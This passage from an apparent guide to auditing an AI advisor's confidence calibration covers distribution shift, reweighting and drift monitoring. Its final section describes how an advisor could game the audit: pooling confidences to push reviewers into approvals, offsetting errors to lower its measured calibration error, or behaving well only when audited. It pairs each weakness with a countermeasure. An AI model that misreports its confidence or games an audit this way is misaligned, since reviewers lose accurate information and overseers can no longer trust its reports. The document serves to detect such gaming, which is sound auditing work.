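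The next table shows how the insurer's intervals would narrow if the measured gap stayed at 0.038. The standard errors include the design effect of 1.3, and the tolerance is again 0.05.

| Cases | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence | Verdict from the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −0.022 to 0.098 | −0.061 to 0.137 | Undecided |
| 1,000 | 0.008 to 0.068 | −0.008 to 0.084 | Undecided |
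| 4,000 | 0.023 to 0.053 | 0.014 to 0.062 | Undecided |
| 20,000 | 0.031 to 0.045 | 0.027 to 0.049 | Within |

The auditor can stop as soon as the verdict is "within" or "beyond". The chance of a wrong verdict is at most about 5%, however long she continues. An advisor with a smaller gap would get a "within" verdict much sooner, after about 1,300 cases if the measured gap were 0.010.

Because the running gap averages over the whole record, it responds slowly when an advisor gets worse. If an advisor was calibrated for 4,000 cases and then overconfident by 15 points for the next 400, its running gap would be only 1.4 points.

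## When the cases or the advisor change

An audit covers claims from one period, but the insurer wants to rely on it for later claims. By then the kinds of claim, the customers or the advisor may have changed. Such a change is called a distribution shift. How useful the old record remains depends on what has changed.

### A changed mix of cases

At a stated confidence of 0.95, 30% of the insurer's recommendations concerned high-stakes claims. The advisor was right on 80% of those and 94.3% of the others, or 90% overall. Suppose the insurer takes on more commercial customers and the high-stakes share rises to 60%. The share right falls to

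0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.943 = 0.857,

and the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.093, although the advisor is exactly as good at each kind of claim as before.

Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of cases changes but the chance of each outcome for a given case does not. Covariate shift does not always affect calibration. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that the share of correct answers at a confidence level stays the same if and only if answers to the new cases at that level are, on average, as likely to be correct as answers to the old ones. Moving from motor to home claims would therefore not affect calibration if the advisor is equally accurate on both at each confidence level.

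Calibration within each group protects an audit against this kind of change. If the advisor had been right on 95% of the high-stakes claims and 95% of the others, it would have been right on 95% of any mix of the two. But this protection covers only the groups that the auditor checked, and few audit tables record how difficult a case was. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. If the insurer began to settle simple claims automatically and sent only the hard ones to the advisor, overconfidence would probably grow.

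### A changed base rate

Suppose half of all claims in one region are invalid, and the advisor gives a certain claim an 80% chance of being invalid. In another region only 20% are invalid, but invalid claims look the same in both regions, and so do valid ones. This is label shift. A suspicious-looking claim in the second region is more likely to be a valid one that happens to look suspicious, so the right probability is lower. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, give the correction, which multiplies odds:

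new odds = old odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)],

where π₀ is the old base rate and π the new one. A probability of 0.80 means odds of 4. Multiplying by 0.25/1 gives odds of 1, so 0.80 should become 0.50.

An advisor that still states 0.80 is now overconfident by 30 points when it calls a claim invalid. When it calls a claim valid with a confidence of 0.80, the same correction gives 0.94, so it is underconfident by 14 points. These errors can cancel completely. If the advisor states 0.80 for every claim and called half of them invalid in the first region, it will call 32% invalid in the second. It will be right on half of those and on 94% of the rest, which is 80% overall. An auditor who recorded only confidences and outcomes would find no gap, so the audit table also needs a column for the recommendation.

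Calibration by claim type does not protect the audit here, because the chance that a claim with given features is invalid has changed. The audit's findings would still hold only if it had already covered a set of cases with the lower base rate and found the advisor calibrated on them.

### A changed relation between cases and outcomes

Fraudsters may learn to imitate genuine invoices, or a court may change what a policy covers. A recommendation on the same kind of claim, with the same stated confidence, then has a different chance of being right. Suppose a new fraud affects a fifth of the claims on which the advisor states 0.85 confidence, and the advisor is still right on 79% of the others. Its overall accuracy on these claims could then be anywhere from 63%, if it is wrong on every affected claim, to 83%, if it is right on all of them. When the provider replaces the model, the change affects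 every recommendation, so the old record puts no limits on the new accuracy. Good past results in every group of claims don't rule out these problems, because the change can happen within each group.

The old claims are still useful after a model update, though the old confidences are not. An investigator has already established which claims were valid, so the insurer can put them to the new version and score its answers the same day. This is only a first check, because the new model may have seen those claims in training and the insurer cannot know how its reviewers would have replied to the new answers.

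Several changes can combine to worsen a clinical model's calibration. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Care had improved, and surgeons may have become more willing to operate on high-risk patients. The model's ability to rank patients by risk showed no systematic decline, so a check of ranking alone would have missed the growing overestimate. Models of kidney injury built on data from 2003 followed the same pattern, increasingly overestimating risk up to 2012.

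### Reweighting the old record

If only the mix has changed, the auditor can correct the old record without collecting new outcomes. Importance weighting counts each old case according to how much more common its kind has become:

wᵢ = (share of new cases like case i) / (share of old cases like case i),

calibration gap = Σ wᵢ(vᵢ − yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ.

At 0.95, high-stakes claims get a weight of 0.6/0.3 = 2 and the others get 0.4/0.7 = 0.57. The weighted gap is 0.093, as above. When cases differ in many ways at once, the auditor can train a classifier to tell new cases from old ones. A case's weight is the classifier's odds that the case is new, multiplied by the number of old cases and divided by the number of new ones.

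Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 200² / (60 × 2² + 140 × 0.57²) ≈ 140.

This formula assumes that outcomes vary equally in all groups. High-stakes outcomes vary more, so the standard error is 3.2 points, not the 3.0 expected from 140 cases.

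The method becomes unreliable when the old record has few cases like the new ones. Suppose only 2 of the 200 old claims came from abroad, but 30% of the new ones do. Each of those two gets a weight of 30 and makes up 15% of the estimate, so a different outcome on one of them would change the estimated share the advisor got right by 15 points. The effective sample size is 21. Dong and colleagues cite this instability as the main weakness of importance weighting.

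If foreign claims make up 30% of the new cases but the old record has none, their weight would be 0.3/0, which is undefined. Software that weights only the old cases will still produce a number, but it will leave out the foreign claims. The auditor should report a range instead. If the advisor is right on 90% of the familiar claims, it is right on between 63% and 93% of all claims, depending on how many of the foreign ones it gets right.

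Under label shift, the weights depend on the outcome class. In the example with two regions, invalid claims get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and valid ones 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. If the advisor called 100 claims invalid with confidence 0.80, the 80 that were invalid count as 32 and the 20 that were valid also count as 32. The weighted share right is 0.50, which matches the odds formula.

### Estimates that need no new labels

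The label-shift correction requires the new base rate, which the insurer may not know until its investigators finish. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) describes two established ways to estimate that rate from the advisor's output alone.

One method estimates the new base rate of invalid claims from the advisor's known error rates. In the first region, the advisor labelled 80% of invalid claims and 20% of valid claims as invalid. If it labels 32% of the new claims as invalid, the new base rate is (0.32 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.20. The other method, expectation-maximisation, starts with the old base rate as its estimate. It adjusts every probability to that estimate, takes their average as the next estimate, and repeats. Here the estimate goes from 0.50 to 0.39, 0.32 and 0.28, and eventually settles at 0.20.

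Both methods assume that valid and invalid claims still look the way they did. If the base rate stayed at 50% but fraudsters became better at hiding, so that the advisor caught only 60% of invalid claims, it would call 40% of all claims invalid. The first method would then report a base rate of 33%, although only the relation between a claim's appearance and its validity had changed. Expectation-maximisation also requires probabilities that were fully calibrated on the old cases. Zhang and colleagues propose a method with a weaker requirement. It starts by treating the most confident predictions as correct, and it did better than expectation-maximisation on two collections of images, but an auditor who suspects overconfidence would find that starting assumption hard to justify.

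Dey and colleagues designed their probe method for wider changes. The probe is a separate model that predicts whether an answer is right, using more information than the stated confidence. They train it on old cases with known outcomes and apply it to new cases without outcomes. They then use isotonic regression to fit a rising curve from the stated confidence to the probe's predictions, which shows the confidence the advisor should have stated.

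The probe can be wrong about individual cases, as long as its errors average out at each stated confidence. In a simulation, Dey and colleagues compared three probes with the same squared error. Two had errors that cancelled out at each confidence, and their corrections were almost perfect. The third was off by 8 points everywhere, and its correction had the same error no matter how many cases they added.

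Kong and colleagues correct an advisor's confidences using a second model that they assume is calibrated. If this reference model gives the advisor's recommendations an average 0.70 chance of being right, but the advisor's confidences average 0.785, the two cannot both be calibrated, whatever the outcomes. The method makes the smallest change to the advisor's confidences that would allow both to be calibrated. On one set of exam questions, it reduced the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.127 to 0.035. It reduced the ECE less for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.253 to 0.134, for which the reference model was less informative. Kong and colleagues fitted and tested the correction on questions from the same benchmark, so these results do not show whether a reference model stays calibrated after a shift.

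Unlabelled cases cannot confirm any of these assumptions. Dey and colleagues prove that two sets of new cases can be indistinguishable to the probe but have different shares of correct answers at the same confidence. If those shares are 80% and 90%, any single correction will be off by at least 5 percentage points for at least one set.

The auditor draws a random sample of new cases, obtains their outcomes, and averages the difference between the estimate and the outcome at each confidence level. If the sample has 100 cases at 0.95 confidence and the advisor is right in about 86% of them, this average has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. She would then have an 80% chance of detecting an error of about 10 points, but could easily miss smaller ones. She can also use the outcomes to correct the estimate, as in prediction-powered inference.

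Before replacing the stated confidences with corrected ones, the insurer should test whether the correction improves the Brier score on new labelled cases. Dey and colleagues do this with a bet of the same kind as an e-value. In 47,400 replayed comparisons, their test led to a beneficial correction being adopted 43% of the time, compared with 15% for a more conventional test.

### Recent experiments with confidence under shift

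Dey and colleagues tested the probe method on two small language models, with shifts in difficulty, task and subject. They used 500 labelled old questions and 500 unlabelled new ones. In all six settings, the method's Brier score was 4.9% to 16.4% lower than that of a correction fitted to the old labels. On a shift to harder mathematics problems, the method helped Llama overall but made it worse on elementary algebra, and it showed no clear benefit for Qwen.

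A correction can also disrupt decisions. On those mathematics problems, Qwen's highest confidence fell from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so under a rule that accepts answers at 0.90 or above, the share accepted without review dropped from 73% to zero.

Other recent results are similarly uneven:

- *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) moved a confidence estimator between groups of languages. The ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's internal word probabilities. But another version of the method, which had done well without a shift, did worse than those raw probabilities when moved between sets of mathematics problems.
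- *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports that probes and separate assessor models improved calibration on familiar tasks but did not consistently keep the gains on programming and factual questions.
- *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics to state better confidences. Calibration also improved on science and trivia questions, though clear deviations remained.

Even a benchmark's own test set can differ from the data provided for tuning. Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, studied a simple classifier that sorts African-language news and tweets. For each text, it keeps every label whose probability passes a threshold. The threshold is set so that the kept labels include the right one 90% of the time. When they set the thresholds on the official development data for tweets and checked them on the official test data, the kept labels included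 the right one 87.9% of the time overall, but only 79.8% for Moroccan Arabic and 84.8% for both Algerian Arabic and Nigerian Pidgin. After they pooled the two sets and divided them at random, all three languages were back at 90%.

Each language already had its own threshold, but this did not protect against changes within a language. The classifier did much worse on languages missing from its training data. With a threshold set on the other languages, it labelled 9.3% of Oromo tweets without human help and got 33.8% of those right, about the same as guessing among three labels.

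### Detecting a change

An auditor can react faster with a moving window, which covers only the latest cases, than with the running gap. The window's length determines what it can detect. Suppose an advisor with the insurer's mix of confidences was calibrated until now, and the alarm sounds when the gap in the window exceeds three standard errors, which include the design effect of 1.3.

| Window | Alarm limit | Cases until the average gap reaches the limit, after a jump to 15 points | After a jump to 10 points |
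|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 100 cases | 13.4 points | 89 | Never |
| Latest 400 cases | 6.7 points | 179 | 268 |

The short window detects the larger jump sooner. It would notice the smaller one only by luck.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids the choice of window. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, designed one that needs only stated probabilities and outcomes. The auditor chooses an error worth detecting, for example that the true odds of being right are half the stated odds. This turns a stated v of 0.95 into g = 0.905. After each outcome the chart moves to

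S = max(0, previous S + W),

where W is ln(g/v) for a right recommendation and ln((1 − g)/(1 − v)) for a wrong one. At 0.95, a right recommendation lowers S by 0.05 and a wrong one raises it by 0.64. The alarm sounds when S passes a limit.

W is the logarithm of the multiplier in the betting test, with g as the alternative q. Unlike the logarithm of the capital in that test, S cannot fall below zero. In the betting test, the auditor loses capital during a long calibrated period and must win it back before she can detect a later decline. The chart restarts from zero, so it reacts sooner, but it will eventually give a false alarm about any advisor, however well calibrated.

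Franck and colleagues set the limit by simulation, so that a calibrated advisor has the same small chance of a false alarm at every step. When that chance was 0.5%, false alarms came after 205 to 234 steps on average. When the odds were wrong by a factor of two, or the probabilities were too extreme or too cautious, the alarm came after 28 to 43 steps with one case per step, and 16 to 20 with three.

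An insurer with 1,000 cases a year would get four or five false alarms a year at that setting. Its real alarms would also come later than in the simulations, which spread the probabilities evenly from 0 to 1. When the true odds are half the stated ones, S rises by an average of 0.057 per case at a confidence of 0.50, but only 0.017 at 0.95.

*KAISEN* (2026) compared two alarm limits on clinical risk models. The researchers introduced a change halfway through each of 48 runs of 40 time windows. With a limit of four standard deviations, the chart detected 41 of the changes, half of them immediately, and gave 59 false alarms. With the stricter limit of eight, it detected 38, with a median delay of two windows, and gave 11 false alarms.

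All these charts need outcomes, which the insurer has only after 180 days. Some signs of change are available immediately, such as the mix of claims, how often the advisor uses each confidence value, and how often it calls a claim invalid. Neither a change in these figures nor the lack of one shows whether calibration has worsened, but a change is a reason to investigate a sample of recent claims early.

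After an alarm, Franck and colleagues advise asking whether someone updated the model, whether conditions have changed, and whether new kinds of case have appeared. If the cause is gradual drift, adjusting the stated confidences may be enough. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that simple recalibration on the most recent data worked better than other strategies when updates were frequent. Refitting the whole model never did better and often needed much more data. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a system for COVID-19 patients in New York that checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients after every 500 new ones and updated the models when the error passed a threshold. The updated models always did better than the originals.

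### How long an audit stays valid

Van Calster and colleagues write that every prediction model has an expiration date, which is usually implicit. The insurer can make it explicit by treating an audit as valid until a fixed date, a monitoring alarm or one of the events in the table below, whichever comes first.

The date depends on how much room the audit left and how fast calibration might drift:

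period of validity = (tolerance − upper end of the interval) / expected drift per year.

Suppose an advisor's measured gap is 0.010, with an interval that ends at 0.040, and the tolerance is 0.05. If earlier audits suggest a drift of 0.02 a year towards overconfidence, the audit is valid for six months, because the upper end of the interval would then reach the tolerance. Without earlier audits, a year is a reasonable maximum. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* provides a precedent for yearly review in QRISK, which its developers now update every year.

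An audit's validity period should start when the advisor gave the last audited recommendation, not when the auditor published the result. If outcomes take 180 days, an audit valid for six months would expire at about the time the last outcome arrived. An insurer in that position needs continuous spot checks or a faster way to settle a sample of claims.

| Event | What the insurer can keep | What it needs next |
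|---|---|---|
| New model version, instructions or settings | Settled claims and their outcomes | A test on settled claims, then a new audit of live conversations |
| New users, such as another region, language or team of reviewers | Results for the existing users | A random sample of cases from the new users |
| New task, such as estimating the amount to pay | Nothing about calibration | A new outcome rule and a full audit |
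| New mix of familiar claims | Results within each group | Importance weights, and new cases if the effective sample size is too small |
| New base rate | The old record, if valid and invalid claims each look as before | The odds correction, checked on a fresh sample |

A new group of users needs its own sample even when an advisor has done well in many places. Van Calster and colleagues report a test of one COVID-19 mortality model on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. On average, 0.65 deaths occurred for every death the model predicted, but the ratio expected in a new group ranged from 0.23 to 1.89. Vangala and Navya found that 100 to 200 labels per language were enough to set a threshold, but the insurer should plan for about 309 cases, the number needed for a tolerance of 5 points at a stated confidence of 0.90.

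## Advisors that adapt to the audit

An advisor can look calibrated while knowing nothing about its cases, or stay calibrated while hiding most of what it knows. The tests so far took the stated confidences as given, but a strategic advisor chooses them to pass the audit or to influence the decision. This can happen without intent, because a developer who keeps the model version with the lowest calibration error also keeps any behavior that lowers that error.

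### Calibration without knowledge

Forecasting theorists drop the assumption that outcomes follow a fixed distribution and treat the problem as a game. In each round, a forecaster states a probability while an opponent picks the outcome, and then each sees the other's choice. The opponent stands for anything the world might do, such as a new kind of fraud that appears as soon as the advisor adjusts to the last one. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster with no knowledge of how the outcomes arise can still be calibrated in the long run, whatever sequence occurs.

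To do this, it has to randomise. An opponent who knew a fixed rule could predict each forecast, then choose outcome 1 whenever the forecast was below 0.5 and outcome 0 otherwise. Every forecast would miss by at least 0.5, and the ECE would never fall below that. Sergiu Hart later found a short proof that randomising is enough, which Dai and Fishelson (2026) outline in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*:

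1. Suppose the forecaster did know the opponent's current probability of choosing 1. It could round that probability to the nearest of ten evenly spaced values and state the result. Rounding would add at most 0.05 to the ECE, and over 1,000 cases chance would add at most about 0.05 on average.
2. In reality the forecaster doesn't know that probability. But this is a finite game in which both sides may randomise, so the minimax theorem of game theory applies. If a player can keep its expected loss below some level against every strategy it knows about in advance, it also has a single randomised strategy that does so against all of them.

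After 1,000 cases, the expected ECE is therefore at most 0.10, whatever the outcomes are. With 10,000 cases and 20 values, rounding adds at most 0.025 and chance at most 0.022, for a total of at most 0.047. A forecaster that has never read a claim can therefore have an expected ECE within a tolerance of 0.05.

The strategy works only if the forecaster sees the outcomes. A forecaster that never saw them would have an ECE of at least 0.5 in at least one of two cases: every recommendation proves right, or every one proves wrong. The guarantee also assumes that each outcome arrives before the next forecast, but the insurer's outcomes take 180 days. If the base rate is stable and roughly known, though, an ignorant advisor can simply state that rate instead.

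### How fast an ignorant forecaster can become calibrated

The best number of values in Hart's argument grows with the cube root of the number of cases, n, so the guaranteed ECE shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3). (The papers usually give the total error, which is n times larger.) That rate stood for more than two decades, until researchers improved it in 2025 by an unspecified amount. Dai and Fishelson give the first explicit improvement, to about n^(−0.337). Ignoring constants, this lowers the guaranteed ECE by only 5% for a million cases. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) cites a proof that an opponent can keep any forecaster's ECE at about n^(−0.456) or higher. Halving the guaranteed ECE takes about 7.8 times as many cases at the best known rate, and the lower bound means that no better rate could reduce this below about 4.6 times.

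Distance from calibration is easier to reduce. Ji and Gu (2026) prove in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* that the best possible rate is 1/√n for both this distance and the smooth calibration error. They cite an explicit method that keeps the distance at or below (2√n + 1)/n on every sequence, a bound of 0.064 after 1,000 cases and 0.020 after 10,000. The method doesn't randomise, so an opponent who can predict its forecasts can make every one of them miss by about 0.5. The distance can stay small even then, as it did for the advisor that stated 0.49 and 0.51.

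Passing the audit therefore shows that the advisor's stated confidences were not systematically too high or too low, but not that the advisor knew anything about the claims.

### Tests that an ignorant expert can pass

Stricter tests of the same kind have the same weakness. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, consider an expert who hands over a theory, which gives a probability for the next outcome after every possible history. They call a test manipulable if an expert who knows nothing can pick a theory at random in a way that will probably pass, whatever outcomes follow. Research they review shows that a test is manipulable if it rarely rejects the true theory and uses only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes that followed. Such tests include calibration tests and any bet against the advisor that relies only on its record.

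Choosing among such tests at random does not solve the problem. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that an expert who knows how likely the tester is to pick each one can still make failure unlikely on every sequence.

This matters when a test decides who gets paid. Suppose an insurer pays an expert 100 units and charges the expert 1,000 if their theory fails the test. An expert who knows the truth and has a 1% chance of failing expects to earn 90. If the test is manipulable, an expert who knows nothing might keep the chance of failing to 2% whatever happens, and expect to earn 80. Both accept the contract, so the insurer can't tell from their acceptance which one it hired.

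Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test that can't be manipulated in this sense. For every random method of choosing theories, there are sequences of outcomes on which the expert is certain to fail. But the test needs more than a record. The expert must hand over the complete theory before the first outcome, and the test also uses what the theory would have predicted after histories that never occurred.

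However, those sequences may be very improbable. For any finite list of processes that might generate the data, an ignorant expert can still make failure unlikely under each of them. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that a theory that passes is close to the truth, and they do not recommend the test. An insurer could meet part of the first condition by keeping a frozen copy of the model, which it can query about claims it never received. Olszewski and Sandroni mention three other ways to prevent manipulation: limiting the theories an expert may propose, using a test that takes too much computation to manipulate, and using several tests, since nobody can manipulate all tests at once.

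In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) look for a contract that every expert would accept but some charlatans would refuse. They prove that none exists if neither can learn after signing. If experts can learn, a simple contract may work, in which the expert receives a fee, names the outcome it considers least likely, and pays a penalty if that outcome occurs.

In their example, one of two outcomes has a 3/4 chance, but nobody knows which, and a pilot study points to the likelier one 3/4 of the time. A charlatan with no idea which outcome is likelier pays the penalty half the time, while an expert who runs the study pays it 3/8 of the time. If the fee is 45, the penalty 100 and the study costs 5, the expert expects to gain 45 − 37.5 − 5 = 2.5 and the charlatan expects to lose 5. A charlatan who feels sure which outcome is likelier would still sign, and Whitmeyer and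 Zhang prove that any contract acceptable to experts fails to deter charlatans with some beliefs.

### Pooling by an informed advisor

An advisor that has access to the true chances can pass the audit by reporting them, but it may gain more by withholding some of that information. Suppose it makes 800 recommendations, 400 with a 0.5 chance of being right and 400 with a 0.9 chance, and reports 0.7 for all of them. On average, 200 + 360 = 560 prove right, or 70%, so the reports are calibrated. A reviewer who approves every recommendation above 0.65 approves all 800. If she had known the true chances, she would have approved only the 400 with a 0.9 chance.

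To measure the loss from pooling, suppose an approval gains her 0.35 units if the recommendation is right and loses her 0.65 if it is wrong, so that she breaks even when the probability that it is right is 0.65. Truthful reports would have earned her 400 × (0.9 − 0.65) = 100 units, but the pooled reports earn her 800 × (0.7 − 0.65) = 40. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, describe it as a benefit of calibration that people who act on calibrated forecasts never do worse than if they had acted on the base rate. She does no better than that here, since she would also earn 40 units if she knew only the overall share of recommendations that are right.

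A stricter approval threshold does not protect the reviewer. If she approves only recommendations with a stated confidence of 0.75 or above, the advisor can state 0.75 for the 400 strong recommendations and 240 of the weak ones, and 0.5 for the remaining 160. Of the 640 recommendations at 0.75, 360 + 120 = 480 are right, which is exactly 75%. She approves 640 recommendations instead of 400, and her expected gain is zero.

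Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, prove that calibration permits exactly this kind of pooling. They assume that outcomes come from a process with stable long-run behaviour and that the expert knows the true chance each time. In the long run, any calibrated strategy then produces a mix of forecasts that could also come from pooling truthful forecasts and stating the average chance in each pool. Every such mix with a limited number of values can also be produced by a calibrated strategy. In their example, the chance of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster can say 60% and 40% and stay calibrated by combining days of both kinds, but one who says 100% and 0% will not be calibrated.

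If the penalty for failing the test is large enough, the expert's highest long-run payoff equals what she could get by publicly committing in advance to a rule for what to reveal. Economists call the problem of choosing such a rule Bayesian persuasion. Jain and Perchet apply it to a financial platform that benefits both from precise forecasts and from users who spend time looking for more information. The true chance that the market does well is always 5% or 95%, but for some values of the two benefits, the platform does best by forecasting 15% and 85%. It keeps both forecasts calibrated by giving 15% eight times in nine and 85% otherwise when the true chance is 5%, and doing the reverse when it is 95%.

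Foster and Vohra showed that an expert who knows nothing can also be calibrated, but the payoff she can guarantee herself is generally lower because she has less choice over what to pool. Ignoring the calibration test and learning from her own results doesn't necessarily protect a reviewer. If she favours whichever actions have worked best so far, the informed expert can secure at least the same payoff as under the test, and sometimes more.

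### Measures that reward misreporting

Even an advisor with no stake in the decision may misreport its confidence if someone rewards it for low measured calibration error. Suppose 1,000 recommendations have true chances of being correct that are all different and spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A truthful advisor would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.48, because each confidence value would be compared with only one outcome. An advisor that always said 0.5 would have an ECE of about 0.013.

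That example depends on the many different values, but misreporting can lower the ECE with only three. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes three-day spells in which the chance of rain is 50% on the first day, the second day is always dry and the third is always wet. A truthful forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 300 spells, the share of wet days among those he gave 50% will differ a little from one half, for an average ECE of about 0.008. A strategic forecaster also says 50% for the first day, then waits to see the weather. If it rains, he says 50% for the dry day too, and if it doesn't, he says 50% for the wet one. Exactly half of his 600 days at 50% are wet, so his ECE is zero, although he hid what he knew on 300 days.

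Haghtalab and colleagues call a measure truthful if a forecaster gets the lowest expected error by stating the true probabilities. They found large incentives to misreport in every calibration measure they examined, including the smooth calibration error and the distance from calibration. The Brier score is truthful, but it isn't a calibration measure in their sense, because it doesn't approach zero for a calibrated forecaster as the record grows.

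For independent cases judged together, *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* solved the problem in 2025 with the averaged two-bin calibration error:

ATB = (1/n²) × average over q of [(Σ (vᵢ − yᵢ) for vᵢ < q)² + (Σ (vᵢ − yᵢ) for vᵢ ≥ q)²],

where the boundary q is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected value has two parts. One is the same formula with the true chances pᵢ in place of the outcomes, which is zero for a truthful advisor and never negative. The other is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n², the effect of chance, which doesn't depend on what the advisor states. An ordinary squared binned error divides each bin's squared total by the bin's size, so every extra bin adds noise, and an advisor can lower its score by using fewer values. For the insurer's record, ATB is 0.0013, compared with 0.00015 expected from a truthful advisor with the same confidences.

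A perfectly truthful measure such as ATB does little to deter an advisor that profits from pooling. In a random sample of 800 cases, where on average half have a true chance of 0.5 and half have 0.9, reporting the true chances gives an expected ATB of 0.00021, and reporting 0.7 for every case gives 0.00026. The difference is much smaller than the score's random variation, and the profit from 400 extra approvals could easily outweigh it.

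*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that when outcomes arrive one at a time, no calibration measure can be exactly truthful and also meet two requirements. As the record grows, the measured error must vanish for a calibrated forecaster and must not vanish for a miscalibrated one. The result holds even if the outcomes are independent.

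Their simplest example uses a measure that ignores the order of the cases. A forecaster predicts ten tosses of a fair coin, then ten events that are certain to happen. A truthful forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.5 on each toss and gives each certain event a probability of 1. The tosses all come up tails with probability 1 in 1,024, and the truthful forecasts of 0.5 then look badly wrong. If the forecaster instead keeps saying 0.5 for the certain events, half of the 20 outcomes forecast at 0.5 are ones, so the record looks perfectly calibrated. With enough cases, any measure that distinguishes calibrated records from miscalibrated ones must give the second record a lower error, so a forecaster who lies only in this situation has a lower expected error than one who never lies. The full proof also covers measures that depend on order.

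The guaranteed gain from lying is tiny, since the opportunity is so rare. Gokul and colleagues also construct measures under which truthful forecasts are very nearly optimal, by subtracting an allowance for chance from an existing measure, such as the smooth calibration error, and adding a small multiple of the Brier score. Qiao and Zhao found that truthful forecasts are harder to encourage when the measure must also limit the losses of everyone who acts on them. In the worst case, a forecaster can gain a lot by misreporting under any such measure, but the problem largely disappears if the true chances contain some random noise and the measure uses a random half of the cases.

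### Checks against a strategic advisor

Each of these weaknesses calls for a different check, and none of the checks is complete:

| Weakness | Check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The advisor knows little and states something close to the base rate | Brier score and ability to separate right from wrong recommendations | Whether anyone could have done better |
| The advisor knows more than it states | Comparison with a second forecaster on the same cases | Whether the second forecaster lacks or hides the same information |
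| The advisor pools different kinds of case | Calibration within groups fixed beforehand | Pooling within the groups |
| The advisor offsets old errors with new misreports, or behaves well only when audited | Random selection of cases after the advice | Whether a calibrated advisor knows anything |

Across the 800 pooled recommendations, the Brier score is 0.21, the same as for always stating the base rate. Using the stated confidence to tell a right recommendation from a wrong one works no better than chance. If the advisor had reported truthfully, the Brier score would have been 0.17, and the right recommendation would have had the higher confidence in 74% of right-wrong pairs, counting ties as half. But the auditor sees only the 0.21, and would see the same score if each of the 800 recommendations really had a 0.7 chance of being right.

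A second forecaster can show that better forecasts were possible, even if it is badly calibrated. Suppose a simple model trained on settled claims states 0.6 for the weak recommendations and 0.8 for the strong ones. It is off by 10 points in both groups, but its Brier score is 0.18, which is 0.03 better than the advisor's. Over 800 independent cases, that gap is about ten standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The comparison cannot show whether the advisor hid the difference between the groups or failed to detect it. A second forecaster from a competing provider may also have the same reason to hide it.

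If the audit table has a column separating weak cases from strong ones, the auditor can find the pooling without a second forecaster, because the calibration gap is +0.20 in one group and −0.20 in the other. She should fix the groups beforehand and withhold the list of groups from the advisor's developer until the audit is over. An advisor that knew the list could aim to be calibrated in exactly those groups, and tests that check calibration in many subsets of periods can also be manipulated.

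Random selection works best against the strategic weather forecaster. If the auditor scores a random half of the days, the forecaster no longer knows which errors to offset. His expected ECE rises from zero to about 0.011, the same as the truthful forecaster's on such a sample, so in this example he gains nothing by lying. Haghtalab and colleagues use this idea in their own measure, which averages the smooth calibration error over random subsets of the cases. They prove that truthful forecasts then have an expected error within a constant factor of the lowest possible. The insurer's random spot checks have a similar effect if the advisor cannot tell which cases will be checked. Withholding the outcomes from the advisor until the audit ends also prevents it from offsetting its errors. Random selection does not expose an ignorant advisor, because a random sample of calibrated forecasts will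 usually look calibrated too.

The confidences in a complete record can also match the outcomes too closely. If a truthful advisor used the insurer's five confidence values on independent cases, fewer than one record in 1,000 would have a chi-square total below 0.2. A total that low suggests that the advisor was offsetting its errors, or that someone fitted the confidences to the audited outcomes.
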